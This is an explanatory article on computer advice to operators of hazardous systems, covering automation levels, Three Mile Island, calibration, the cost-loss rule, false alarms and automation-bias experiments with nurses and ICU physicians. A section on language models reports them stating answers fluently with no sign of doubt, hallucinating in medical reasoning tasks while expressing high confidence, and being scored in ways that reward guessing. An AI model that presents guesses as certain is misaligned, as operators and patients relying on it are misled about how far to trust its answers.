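# Decision support for human operators when the advice may be imprecise or wrong

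## What operator decision support is and the argument for tolerating its errors

Operator decision support is the use of computers to inform and advise people who run hazardous systems such as nuclear reactors, aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and intensive care wards. In a chemical plant, for example, an operator might watch a vessel in which two liquids react and give off heat. When the temperature begins to climb, a diagnostic program compares the climb with the patterns of known faults and reports a probable loss of cooling water, with the vessel likely to reach its temperature limit in 10 to 20 minutes. The operator checks the flow meter on the cooling line, finds the reading low and starts the standby pump. If the pump failed, a separate temperature switch would cut off the supply of reactants at the limit, without help from the program or the operator.

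The person at the desk is the operator, the trained person who decides and acts. Pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians are also operators. The diagnostic program is an advisory system, which gives information, forecasts or recommendations but cannot itself act on the hazardous process. The temperature switch performs a safety function, which means the plant relies on it to bring the process to a safe state. A safety function may also be manual, as when a written procedure requires the operator to press the emergency shutdown button at a certain temperature.

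A protective layer is any barrier that can stop an accident sequence by itself. The switch is one, and a valve that vents the vessel at high pressure could be another. A layer is independent if the failure of another layer does not disable it. If the switch and the vent valve took their readings from the same sensor, they would not be independent, because a fault in that sensor could disable both.

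The message was imprecise because it gave a range of times, and it could also have been wrong. If the real cause had been too rich a mixture, the operator might have spent several minutes on a cooling line that was working properly. Whether a plant should accept that risk depends on what the program does for the operator and on what safeguards remain if the program and the operator both fail.

### The four stages of automation

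Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In the chemical plant, sensors gather the temperatures and a display shows them, the program infers a loss of cooling and projects the time left, and a more advanced program might recommend the standby pump. Starting the pump belongs to the fourth stage.

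Advisory systems work in the first three stages. A machine can take over more or less of each stage, and Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for the choice of action. Near the bottom, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. On the next step up, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and on the step after that, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Systems on those two steps are no longer advisory because they can act on the process, even though a person still sits in front of them and the screen may look similar.

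The same paper warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who starts from a diagnosis on a screen has to check it, which is a different job from forming one. The four stages are a sound way to classify what a machine contributes, but a weaker guide to how the operator will use it. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with their fellow researcher Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often disagree with observations in real settings.

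### From Three Mile Island to *Safe and Sound*

Much of the early work on advice for control rooms followed the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in its cooling circuit rose, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open while the instruments showed it closed, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

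No gauge showed whether water covered the reactor core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so the designers had seen no need for one. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure, and that level was high. They turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate, and cut back the emergency cooling water because it might fill the pressurizer completely. The core overheated and partly melted, but the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

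The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. Operators who relied on the light did not heed other indications. In terms of the four stages, the light presented an inference (the valve received the signal, so it presumably closed) as a measurement. The rest of the control room was little help. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, and operators testified that a tag hanging on the panel hid one of the lights for an emergency feedwater valve.

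An obvious remedy was a computer that would sort the signals and point to the fault. The NRC required plants to install a safety parameter display, a console that brings the most important readings together, and it considered something more ambitious called a disturbance analysis system. This would recognise a developing upset early and offer the operator possible solutions. The NRC's *Task I.D*, the part of its post-accident programme that dealt with control rooms, contains an estimate of what such a system would be worth. The staff assumed that it would reduce operator errors by 2%. They also assumed that operators could respond to 80% of the relevant upsets, and that a quarter of those responses would avert a shutdown. For a pressurized water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, the sum was

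4.63 upsets a year × 0.80 × 0.25 ≈ 0.93 shutdowns avoided a year.

The staff counted only upsets that seemed to leave more than about 30 minutes for detection or before shutdown, long enough for the system to diagnose the problem. On these assumptions, the system would reduce the frequency of core melts by 4.4 per million reactor-years and cost a total of about $363 million for 134 plants. The staff gave the idea a medium priority and conceded that the benefits and costs were extremely hard to quantify.

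The whole estimate depended on the 2%, which was a judgment. The calculation also has no separate term for cases where the system would misdiagnose an upset and mislead an operator. One can read the 2% as a net figure that already subtracts those cases, but then the calculation assumes what a buyer of the system would want to know.

Expert systems spread through medicine and industry during the 1980s. These advisory programs apply knowledge gathered from human specialists, often in the form of rules. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial for a knowledge engineering journal, Fox (1990) described growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. Fox cited the Boden Report of 1989, written for Britain's Council for Science and Society, in connection with calls to restrict unsupervised or autonomous systems in safety-critical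 situations. Such restrictions leave room for supervised systems. Fox also favoured supervision, writing that people must be able to trace the reasons for an error, and that a skilled supervisor should have overriding control "where it is practical and appropriate" and be able to inspect the options, data and assumptions behind a conclusion.

A decade later, in *Safe and sound*, Fox and Subrata Das (2000) insisted that designers should apply the same intelligence, artificial and human, to guaranteeing safety as to getting the task done. They worked on software for the care of real patients at a cancer research institute. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) explained that they wanted design tools with a strong enough basis in formal logic to give some guarantees of quality. The result was PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying software that supports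 medical decisions and care plans.

Formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specified behaviour suits the world in which the program will run. Harper made this point in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a response to an email debate among safety engineers in the autumn of 2000. A medical program may follow its rules perfectly and still give bad advice because the rules do not fit the patient.

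Harper passed on blunter advice for anyone who had to build AI into a critical system at that time. They should first try to redesign the system so that it does not need the AI. If the customer refuses, they should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components that can block a dangerous action. If no reasonable interlock exists, they should withdraw from the project. Harper was writing about intelligent systems in general, including ones that act on their own. The first step looks too strict for a purely advisory system, but the second remains part of almost every later defence of fallible advice.

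### The argument in five premises

Writers on safety seldom set out that defence in one place. Fox's supervisor supplies one part of it and Harper's interlock another. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The operator, not the advisory system, takes the action.
2. The operator can recognise bad advice in time.
3. Results with the advice are better overall than results without it.
4. If the operator and the advisory system both err, something independent prevents the worst.
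5. People use the system as its designers intended.

If all five hold, the conclusion is that a plant or a hospital can safely use advice that is imprecise and sometimes wrong. A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Let *w* be the chance that the advice is wrong on a given occasion. Let *a* be the chance that the operator makes a harmful error after wrong advice, *b* the chance after sound advice, and *u* the chance with no advice at all. The third premise then requires that

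*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* < *u*.

Suppose that an operator errs on 10% of occasions without advice and on 5% with sound advice. Suppose also that the advice is wrong 5% of the time, and that wrong advice leads to a harmful error in 40% of cases. The aided operator then errs on 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 6.75% of occasions, a clear improvement. If the advice is instead wrong 10% of the time and leads to a harmful error in 90% of those cases, the error rate rises to 13.5%, and the plant would do better to switch the system off. These numbers are invented, but they show that a system that is right 90% of the time can still do net harm if the operator rarely catches its errors.

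The fourth premise multiplies the result by *p*, the chance that the protective layer fails when it is needed. With *p* at 1%, an error rate of 6.75% becomes an accident rate of about 7 in 10,000 occasions. This is valid only if the layer fails no more often when operator and advice have gone wrong than at other times. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which a real assessment could not do.

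Each premise can fail in more than one way. The premise that the operator takes the action is false when the machine acts unless someone vetoes it, or when a program feeds its recommendation straight into a controller. It is true only in name when an employer punishes staff for departing from the recommendation, or when the operator has time only to press "accept". Even when the operator does take the action, that may not protect anyone. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the cooling water because of what the instruments showed.

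To recognise bad advice, operators need evidence other than the advice itself, and the time and knowledge to use it. Fox notes in an editorial that experienced people know what to attend to in a busy environment and when to make an exception to a general rule, but also that they suffer from information overload and lapses of attention. The assumption that operators will recognise bad advice fails if the only other gauge draws on the same sensor as the advisory system, if they have seconds to decide but need minutes to check, or if they do not look at the evidence in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

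The claim that decision support gives better results overall compares operators who use the system with operators who don't. Some bad advice does not refute it, since unaided operators also make mistakes. The claim is false if the system causes more harm than it prevents, which can happen when it prevents many small errors but causes a few very large ones. It can also become false over time, because operators who have learned to discount warnings may discount a correct one. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Academies, 1998) reports that the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain, had so many false alarms in its early years that pilots came to mistrust it.

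Independent protection may not exist. A clinician who gives the wrong dose on bad advice may have no automatic safeguard to stop it reaching the patient. Where protection does exist, the failure of a shared sensor or power supply can disable both it and the advisory system. If the operator can reduce or turn off the protection because of bad information, it is not independent of that information, even when its hardware is separate. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling was pumping water into the reactor circuit until misinformed staff reduced the flow.

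Designers have the least control over the premise that the system will be used as intended. That premise covers who uses the system, for which decision, how much time and other evidence they have, and what safeguards are in place if the advice is wrong. A forecast built to plan next month's maintenance may end up on the screen of someone deciding whether to evacuate a building today. The software and its error rate are the same, but the operator now has minutes instead of weeks, and a missed warning can kill people. These conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. After a system has performed well for a year, managers may shorten the training or leave one person on a shift that used to have two, and the operator whom the designers relied on to catch errors is then no longer there.

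## Kinds of inaccuracy and how much of each a decision can bear

The formula for comparing aided and unaided operators has only two categories of advice, sound and wrong, but real advice is often hard to classify as either. For example, the diagnostic program in the chemical plant gave the operator an estimate of 10 to 20 minutes, which is not simply correct or incorrect. Engineers need to know what kind of inaccuracy the advice has before they can decide how much of it a plant can tolerate.

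Advice can fall short in four ways. It is imprecise if it gives a range or a broad category that contains the truth. It is uncertain if it gives a probability. It is vague if it gives the degree to which something fits a category with no clear boundary, such as "hot". It is wrong if it is false, as when the truth lies outside the range it gives.

| Shortcoming | Message about the vessel | How to check it |
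|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | Between 110 and 150°C in 20 minutes | See whether the temperature in 20 minutes is in the range |
| Uncertain | A 70% chance of passing 130°C within 20 minutes | Collect many such messages and see whether about 70% come true |
| Vague | Hot to degree 0.7 | Compare the temperature with the designers' definition of "hot" |
| Wrong | 115°C in 20 minutes, when the vessel reaches 140°C | Read the thermometer in 20 minutes |

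One message can combine several kinds of inaccuracy. "Probably getting rather hot" is vague about both the temperature and the probability. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that people's understanding of such hedges is fuzzy and differs between languages, so no single percentage can stand for "probably".

### Why a membership of 0.7 is not a 70% chance

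Degrees such as "hot to 0.7" come from fuzzy sets. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) defined a fuzzy set as a class in which each object has a grade of membership, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). One of the paper's examples is the class of numbers much greater than 1, in which 5 might have a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95. Whoever defines the class chooses these grades, which cannot be measured.

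Suppose the plant's designers decide that a vessel is not hot at all at 100°C or below and fully hot at 130°C or above, with the degree rising linearly in between. If a working thermometer shows 121°C, everyone knows the vessel's temperature, and the vessel is hot to degree 0.7.

Now suppose the thermometer has failed, and a program estimates a 70% chance that the vessel is above 130°C. If the program's probabilities are sound, about 70 of every 100 vessels in this situation are above 130°C, some perhaps far above. By contrast, vessels that are hot to degree 0.7 are all at 121°C, so none of them is above 130°C.

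The two kinds of number also follow different arithmetic. In Zadeh's system, the grade of "A and B" is the smaller of the two grades, and the grade of "not A" is 1 minus the grade of A. The vessel at 121°C is therefore "hot and not hot" to degree 0.3, which reasonably describes a borderline case. By contrast, the probability that a vessel is both above 130°C and not above it is zero. If the vessel is also "at high pressure" to degree 0.6, it is hot and at high pressure to degree 0.6. But if two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both occur can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how they are linked. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) argue in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that degrees of truth cannot be probabilities because the probability of a combined event does not follow from the separate probabilities alone.

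UCGIS's *Fuzzy Models*, a reference entry on geographic information, notes that analysts have often applied probability to fuzzy concepts. In a control room, an operator who mistakes a fuzzy membership grade of 0.7 for a 70% chance of overheating might shut down a vessel that is safely at 121°C.

A vague answer can still support a decision if someone has already decided what to do at each degree of membership. Zadeh suggested using two cut-offs and treating an object as a member above the higher one, a non-member below the lower one, and undecided in between. The designers could tell operators to start the standby pump at 0.8 and above, and to look at the trend between 0.4 and 0.8. Safety then depends on whether the designers put the cut-offs at the right temperatures. When the temperature is known, displaying it would usually be simpler.

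### Calibration and coverage

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If a system gives a 70% chance that the vessel will reach 130°C and it stays below, this may be one of the 30% of cases in which it was expected to. Judging the system's probabilities requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. The system is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Ranges are judged by their coverage, which is the share of them that contain the true value. About 90% of 90% ranges should contain it. If only 60% do, the true value falls outside the range four times as often as it should.

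People's intuitive ranges tend to be too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, proposes widening them with a formula. The author guessed that the American football player Tom Brady had passed for between 20,000 and 100,000 career yards, then widened the range to between 13,000 and 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. The author still kept the method, which was reasonable because one success is very little evidence of how often such ranges contain the true value.

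A system can be well calibrated without being useful. If a hazard is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, a program that shows "0.1%" every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help the operator tell a dangerous occasion from a safe one.

Badly calibrated probabilities, on the other hand, can still put cases in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do well to start with those rated highest, but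 would be wrong to treat the ratings as the actual chances of success. The selection probably made the overconfidence look worse, because the model was more likely to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

Users who have a record of past cases can often correct poor calibration themselves. *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson's paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, recommends relabelling the probabilities. If events that a program rates at 60% have happened only 5% of the time, the display should show 5%. A similar correction for ranges, one of the conformal methods, starts from the program's errors on, say, 1,000 past cases. An engineer finds the error size that 90% of them did not exceed and adds that margin on both sides of every new forecast. The new ranges will cover about 90% of cases as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.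 A rare kind of fault may not resemble them, and the operator most needs an accurate range during such a fault.

### A wide range that is right against a narrow one that is wrong

Suppose two programs forecast when a vessel will reach its temperature limit. One gives 10 to 40 minutes and the other 28 to 32 minutes. The vessel reaches the limit after 12 minutes, so only the wide range was right.

Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a coarse estimate is more likely to be correct but tells people less. In one of their experiments, people compared two estimates of how many members the United Nations had in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, even though they knew the right answer was 159, which only the wide one included.

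That preference is sensible for general knowledge, since 159 is close to 150, but an operator has to choose an action. If repairing the cooling line takes 25 minutes and starting the standby pump takes two, operators who trust "28 to 32 minutes" will begin the repair and run out of time. Those who see "10 to 40 minutes" know that the repair may come too late and can start the pump.

An imprecise answer is harmless if every value in its range leads to the same action. If the operator should start the pump whenever the time is under 25 minutes, a range of 5 to 24 minutes is harmless despite its width. A range of 24 to 26 minutes is much narrower but leaves the choice open. The same test applies to wrong answers. If a program forecasts 12 minutes and the true figure is 20, the operator is still right to start the pump. The number of times a program's errors would have led the operator to the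 wrong action is therefore a more useful measure for a plant than the program's average error.

The range must contain the true value, and a well-calibrated 90% range will miss it one time in ten. The dividing point also depends on the decision. The original message of 10 to 20 minutes is precise enough for choosing the pump, but if it takes 15 minutes to clear the building, it is too imprecise for deciding whether there is time to wait before evacuating.

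When the range includes the point where the decision changes, the operator can prepare for the worst value or look for better information. Asking the designers for wider ranges does not help, because a forecast of "0 to 24 hours" would almost always be correct but would rarely help the operator decide. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) raises the question of whether weather forecasters would seem more correct if they widened a temperature forecast to 8–17°C. Anyone buying an advisory system should ask how wide its ranges are as well as how often they contain the true value.

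### A fluent answer with no sign of doubt

Inaccuracy is harder to classify when an operator asks a language model how hot the vessel may safely get with a substitute chemical, and the model replies in a well-written paragraph that the limit is 140°C. The answer is precise and may be right, but it includes no probability, and the model could have written the same paragraph in the same tone from a poor guess. The answer looks certain even though it is uncertain, so the operator has to find out some other way how likely it is to be right.

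*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) attributes this overconfidence partly to how developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. The paper also cites a finding that leading models hallucinated, or made things up, in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even when they did.

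Developers can change how they score a model's answers during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method in which the model earns half a point for declining to answer, so answering raises its expected score only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. Confident errors became rarer as training went on, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed about the same.

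Another remedy is to ask the model for its confidence as a number, which works better in some settings than in others. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried this with two models on 99 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. But rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%. The models made only 17 errors between them, so these figures are rough.

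Results were worse when models had to search for evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six leading laboratories on questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents to the ones containing the answer lowered the accuracy of all six models by 4 to 18 percentage points. According to Sánchez, a model's stated confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so an operator would have little warning of a mistake.

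A more capable model's confidence is not always a better guide to whether its answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Two of the models beat the human tester on a score that penalises misplaced confidence.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the results are uneven because a model states its confidence by generating more text, and it has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. That seems too sweeping for the trivia results, where the stated confidence was informative. But it does explain why a plant should not rely on a stated confidence until someone has compared it with the outcomes of similar questions.

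Asking the same model again is a weak check because its answers are not independent. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. For six of the 17 errors, all three new answers repeated the mistake, so an operator would have seen four matching wrong answers.

### The cost-loss rule

Once operators have a calibrated probability, they still need to know how high it must be before they act. Weather forecasters have used a simple rule for this since the early twentieth century. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would avert. An operator who acts pays *C* whatever happens. An operator who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which comes to *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

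*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio is often small. Richardson lists estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.03 for protecting raisins while they dry. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%, even though the roads will usually stay clear when the chance is just above that.

*L* has to be the loss that the action averts. If the standby pump would prevent only half the damage, the threshold doubles.

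The rule shows how much uncertainty a decision can bear. With a threshold of 0.5%, the operator should act whether the chance of a fault is 5% or 50%, so a program's estimate could be very uncertain and still be good enough. Poor calibration does harm when it moves the probability across the threshold. If a forecaster's "60%" really means 5%, the road authority will send out lorries unnecessarily. If the forecaster errs in the other direction, the authority will leave icy roads untreated.

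Different users of the same forecast can have different thresholds. An advisory system that displays only "alarm" or "no alarm" applies one threshold to all of them, so its designers have in effect made an assumption about everyone's costs and losses. The 50% threshold in the Beam training may suit someone looking up a fact, but it is far too high for an operator with a threshold of 0.5%, for whom a suspicion with a 2% chance of being right is worth hearing.

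### An alarm that is false 98% of the time

In an invented example, a hazard is present on 1 occasion in 1,000 (the base rate). An alarm system detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions. Acting on an alarm costs 1 and fully averts a loss of 200, so the threshold for acting is a hazard probability of 1/200, or 0.5%.

In a million occasions there are 1,000 hazards. The system detects 950 of them and misses 50. It also raises 49,950 false alarms on the 999,000 safe occasions. Of the 50,900 alarms, 98% are false, mainly because safe occasions far outnumber dangerous ones.

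Most people would call this a bad alarm, but an operator should act on it. The chance that a given alarm is real is 950/50,900, or about 1.9%, nearly four times the threshold. To find the average cost of following the alarms, one can use the formula of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research: multiply hits and false alarms by *C* and misses by *L*, add them up and divide by the number of occasions. This gives

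(950 × 1 + 49,950 × 1 + 50 × 200) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.061.

| What the operator does | Average cost per occasion |
|---|---|
| Never acts | 0.200 |
| Always acts | 1.000 |
| Acts on every alarm | 0.061 |
| Acts on one alarm in ten, at random | 0.186 |
| Acts only when there is a hazard (perfect information) | 0.001 |

Following the alarms saves about 70% as much as perfect information would. Once the system raises false alarms on about 19% of safe occasions, only 0.5% of alarms are real, and following them costs as much as ignoring them.

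The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings, which give very different figures for the same system. Richardson uses it for the share of safe occasions on which there is an alarm, which is 5% here. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 98%.

Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable about the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers who spend an hour running up the hill lose about $60 of work at modern prices, and a wolf might kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his alarms could reasonably be false. He was perhaps wrong to expect the villagers to make the same calculation.

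Real operators may not act on every alarm. If they act on only one in ten, the average cost is 0.186, and nearly all of the benefit is gone. Designers therefore have to consider how people will react to an alarm as well as how accurate it is. A quieter version of the system might detect only 70% of hazards but raise false alarms on just 1% of safe occasions. If operators act on every alarm, its average cost is 0.071 per occasion, slightly more than the original's. But the original's average cost stays below 0.071 only if operators act on at least 93% of its alarms. In an experiment with students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*) found that an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses.

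Roulston and Smith calculated how much a forecaster should raise the warning threshold for such users. They assumed that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the share of people who respond to a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. When acting costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, whereas under the plain cost-loss rule it would be close to zero. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather, but this may be a coincidence, because the assumption about how people respond was chosen for its simplicity. For rare events and users with very little patience, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%, because these users ignored most warnings anyway.

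An operator often has a third choice, to check before acting. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, model a process operator who receives alarms from a fallible AI system and can continue, stop the process or gather more information. In the invented example, suppose that a check adds a loss of 0.1 and always shows whether the alarm is real. Checking every alarm and acting only on the real ones reduces the average loss to about 0.016, roughly a quarter of the loss from acting on every alarm. Venger and Dozortsev point out that checking is useless if the operator has no other source to consult or no time to consult it, and that checking may itself be dangerous.

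### What the rule leaves out

The cost-loss rule minimises the average cost over many occasions. That makes sense for gritting roads, where an authority can recover one night's loss over the rest of the winter. But later savings cannot make up for an explosion that destroys a plant and kills people. Richardson shows that the rule can allow for an aversion to large losses by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. This lowers the threshold for acting.

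When the possible loss is catastrophic, the threshold may be so low that the alarm no longer affects the decision. Suppose the loss in the example is 200,000 instead of 200. The threshold falls to 5 in a million, but the chance of a hazard when the alarm is silent is about 53 in a million, because the system misses 5% of hazards. The operator should then take protective action whether or not the alarm sounds. If that action is to shut down, the plant can never run unless the possible loss is reduced by other means, such as the separate switch that cuts off the supply of reactants.

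Some losses may have no acceptable price. Venger and Dozortsev refer to "unacceptable damage" and give their simulated operator a limit on the probability of disaster instead of a price to weigh against the cost of stopping. This avoids putting a price on lives, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and it may be no easier to defend than a price.

The rule also requires a base rate, which is often unknown for rare hazards. In the example, following the alarms saves money only if the hazard is present on more than about 1 occasion in 3,800. Suppose a plant has gone through 2,000 occasions without a hazard. This record is compatible with a base rate as high as 1 in 670, by a standard statistical approximation, but also with 1 in 10,000. At the higher rate the operator should follow the alarms, but at the lower rate following them would cost more than twice as much as ignoring them. The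 operator therefore cannot tell from the plant's own records whether to follow the alarms, even if engineers have measured the alarm system accurately.

Finally, the rule assumes that the same person bears the cost and the loss. A chemical company pays for a shutdown, but its neighbours may suffer most of the harm from a leak. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss of 200, its own threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being real is then not worth acting on for the company, although it is well worth acting on for everyone taken together. Operators may have their own reasons not to act, since they may have to explain an unnecessary shutdown to a manager, while nobody may ask about an ignored alarm if no leak follows.

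## Whether operators notice bad advice

The defence of fallible advice depends on operators recognising bad advice in time to respond. They can fail in two ways. One is to act on wrong advice, as when the diagnostic program in the chemical plant wrongly identifies the cooling water as the problem and the operator starts work on the cooling line without checking the flow meter. The other is to miss a hazard the program did not flag, as when the temperature climbs but the operator does not look at the thermometer because the program shows nothing.

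Automation bias covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem that the system did not flag. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to search for it, once a computer has offered a solution that the person accepts as correct. An operator who assumes all is well because the screen shows no warning behaves in much the same way.

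Wrong advice and missed hazards need different defences. Operators can compare wrong advice with what they know because it appears on the screen. When the system misses a hazard, no warning appears, so operators will find the hazard only if they are already watching the process. Several recent experiments with AI advice test mainly whether people act on wrong advice, so good results in them are only weak evidence that operators will notice missed hazards.

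### Nursing students and a red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, ran one of the largest of these experiments. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patients as if monitoring them remotely. They rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient would soon need emergency care. A good rating was high for patients who would need it and low for those who would not.

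Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Some experimental conditions included only this display. In others, an algorithm added its predicted chance of an emergency (drawn as a solid red bar), annotations pointing to the data that mattered for the patient's condition, or both.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Ohio State University does not define the score behind these percentages, so it is unclear what a fall of more than 100% means. If the score is the size of the error in the ratings, the error more than doubled. If it is the gap in concern between patients in danger and stable patients, the gap reversed, and participants worried more about the stable patients.

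The vital signs on the same display gave the participants the evidence they needed to doubt the algorithm. The annotations hardly changed the ratings, even though they sometimes pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away".

Most of the participants were students, and the 12 nurses were too few to show how much experience would have helped. No participant had to treat a patient based on a rating. But the experiment does show that people can miss a large error even when the contrary evidence is in view. Morey and colleagues want evaluations to include cases where the algorithm performs badly, since a test of average accuracy can easily leave them out.

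### Physicians and extreme doses

Intensive care physicians did much better in an experiment in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician had to set each patient's hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

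In each trial, the physician examined the patient, chose the doses, rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed a recommendation presented as the AI's but written by the researchers. The physician could revise the doses and ask for help again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

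Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials. An unsafe recommendation was an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for unsafe recommendations. That figure also counts cases in which the physician let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion, assuming that the senior colleague would have rejected it. The assumption is reasonable if a senior colleague is available. Junior physicians asked for help in 70% of cases and senior ones in 28%, so a hospital that leaves a junior physician alone at night loses much of this safeguard.

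The physicians stopped about 63 of 76 unsafe recommendations, but also about 44 of 152 safe ones (29%). A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and the physicians behaved the same way, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe recommendations may do little harm with sepsis, where nobody knows the best dose and physicians given identical information prescribed very different amounts. It would matter more if the AI's advice were usually better than the physician's own.

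Physicians were still influenced by bad recommendations that they stopped. Festor and colleagues scored how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). A physician who first chose 100 units, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 140 would score 0.1. These scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But because the unsafe doses were so extreme, moving a small fraction of the way towards them could still change the dose a lot. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. It is somewhat reassuring that the physicians who moved furthest tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

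In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse then followed a script to try, up to three times, to change the physician's mind about the recommendation. Only two of the 38, both junior, accepted an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop.

### How the physicians recognised the bad doses

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and Nagendran and colleagues analysed the usable recordings, which came from 19 of them. The physicians gave more attention to unsafe recommendations, with their eyes resting on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones.

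The physicians did not look clearly more often at any of the AI's four kinds of explanation when its advice was unsafe, though 19 people are too few to rule out a difference. The explanations included a list of the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and a forecast of how the new doses would change the patient's risk of death. Festor and colleagues also found that the physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice.

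A likely explanation is that the physicians compared the recommendation with the dose they had just chosen. A physician who has decided on a small dose and then sees an enormous one can notice the discrepancy without reading an explanation or examining the patient again. If so, the most important safeguard in the experiment was that physicians had to choose a dose before they saw the advice.

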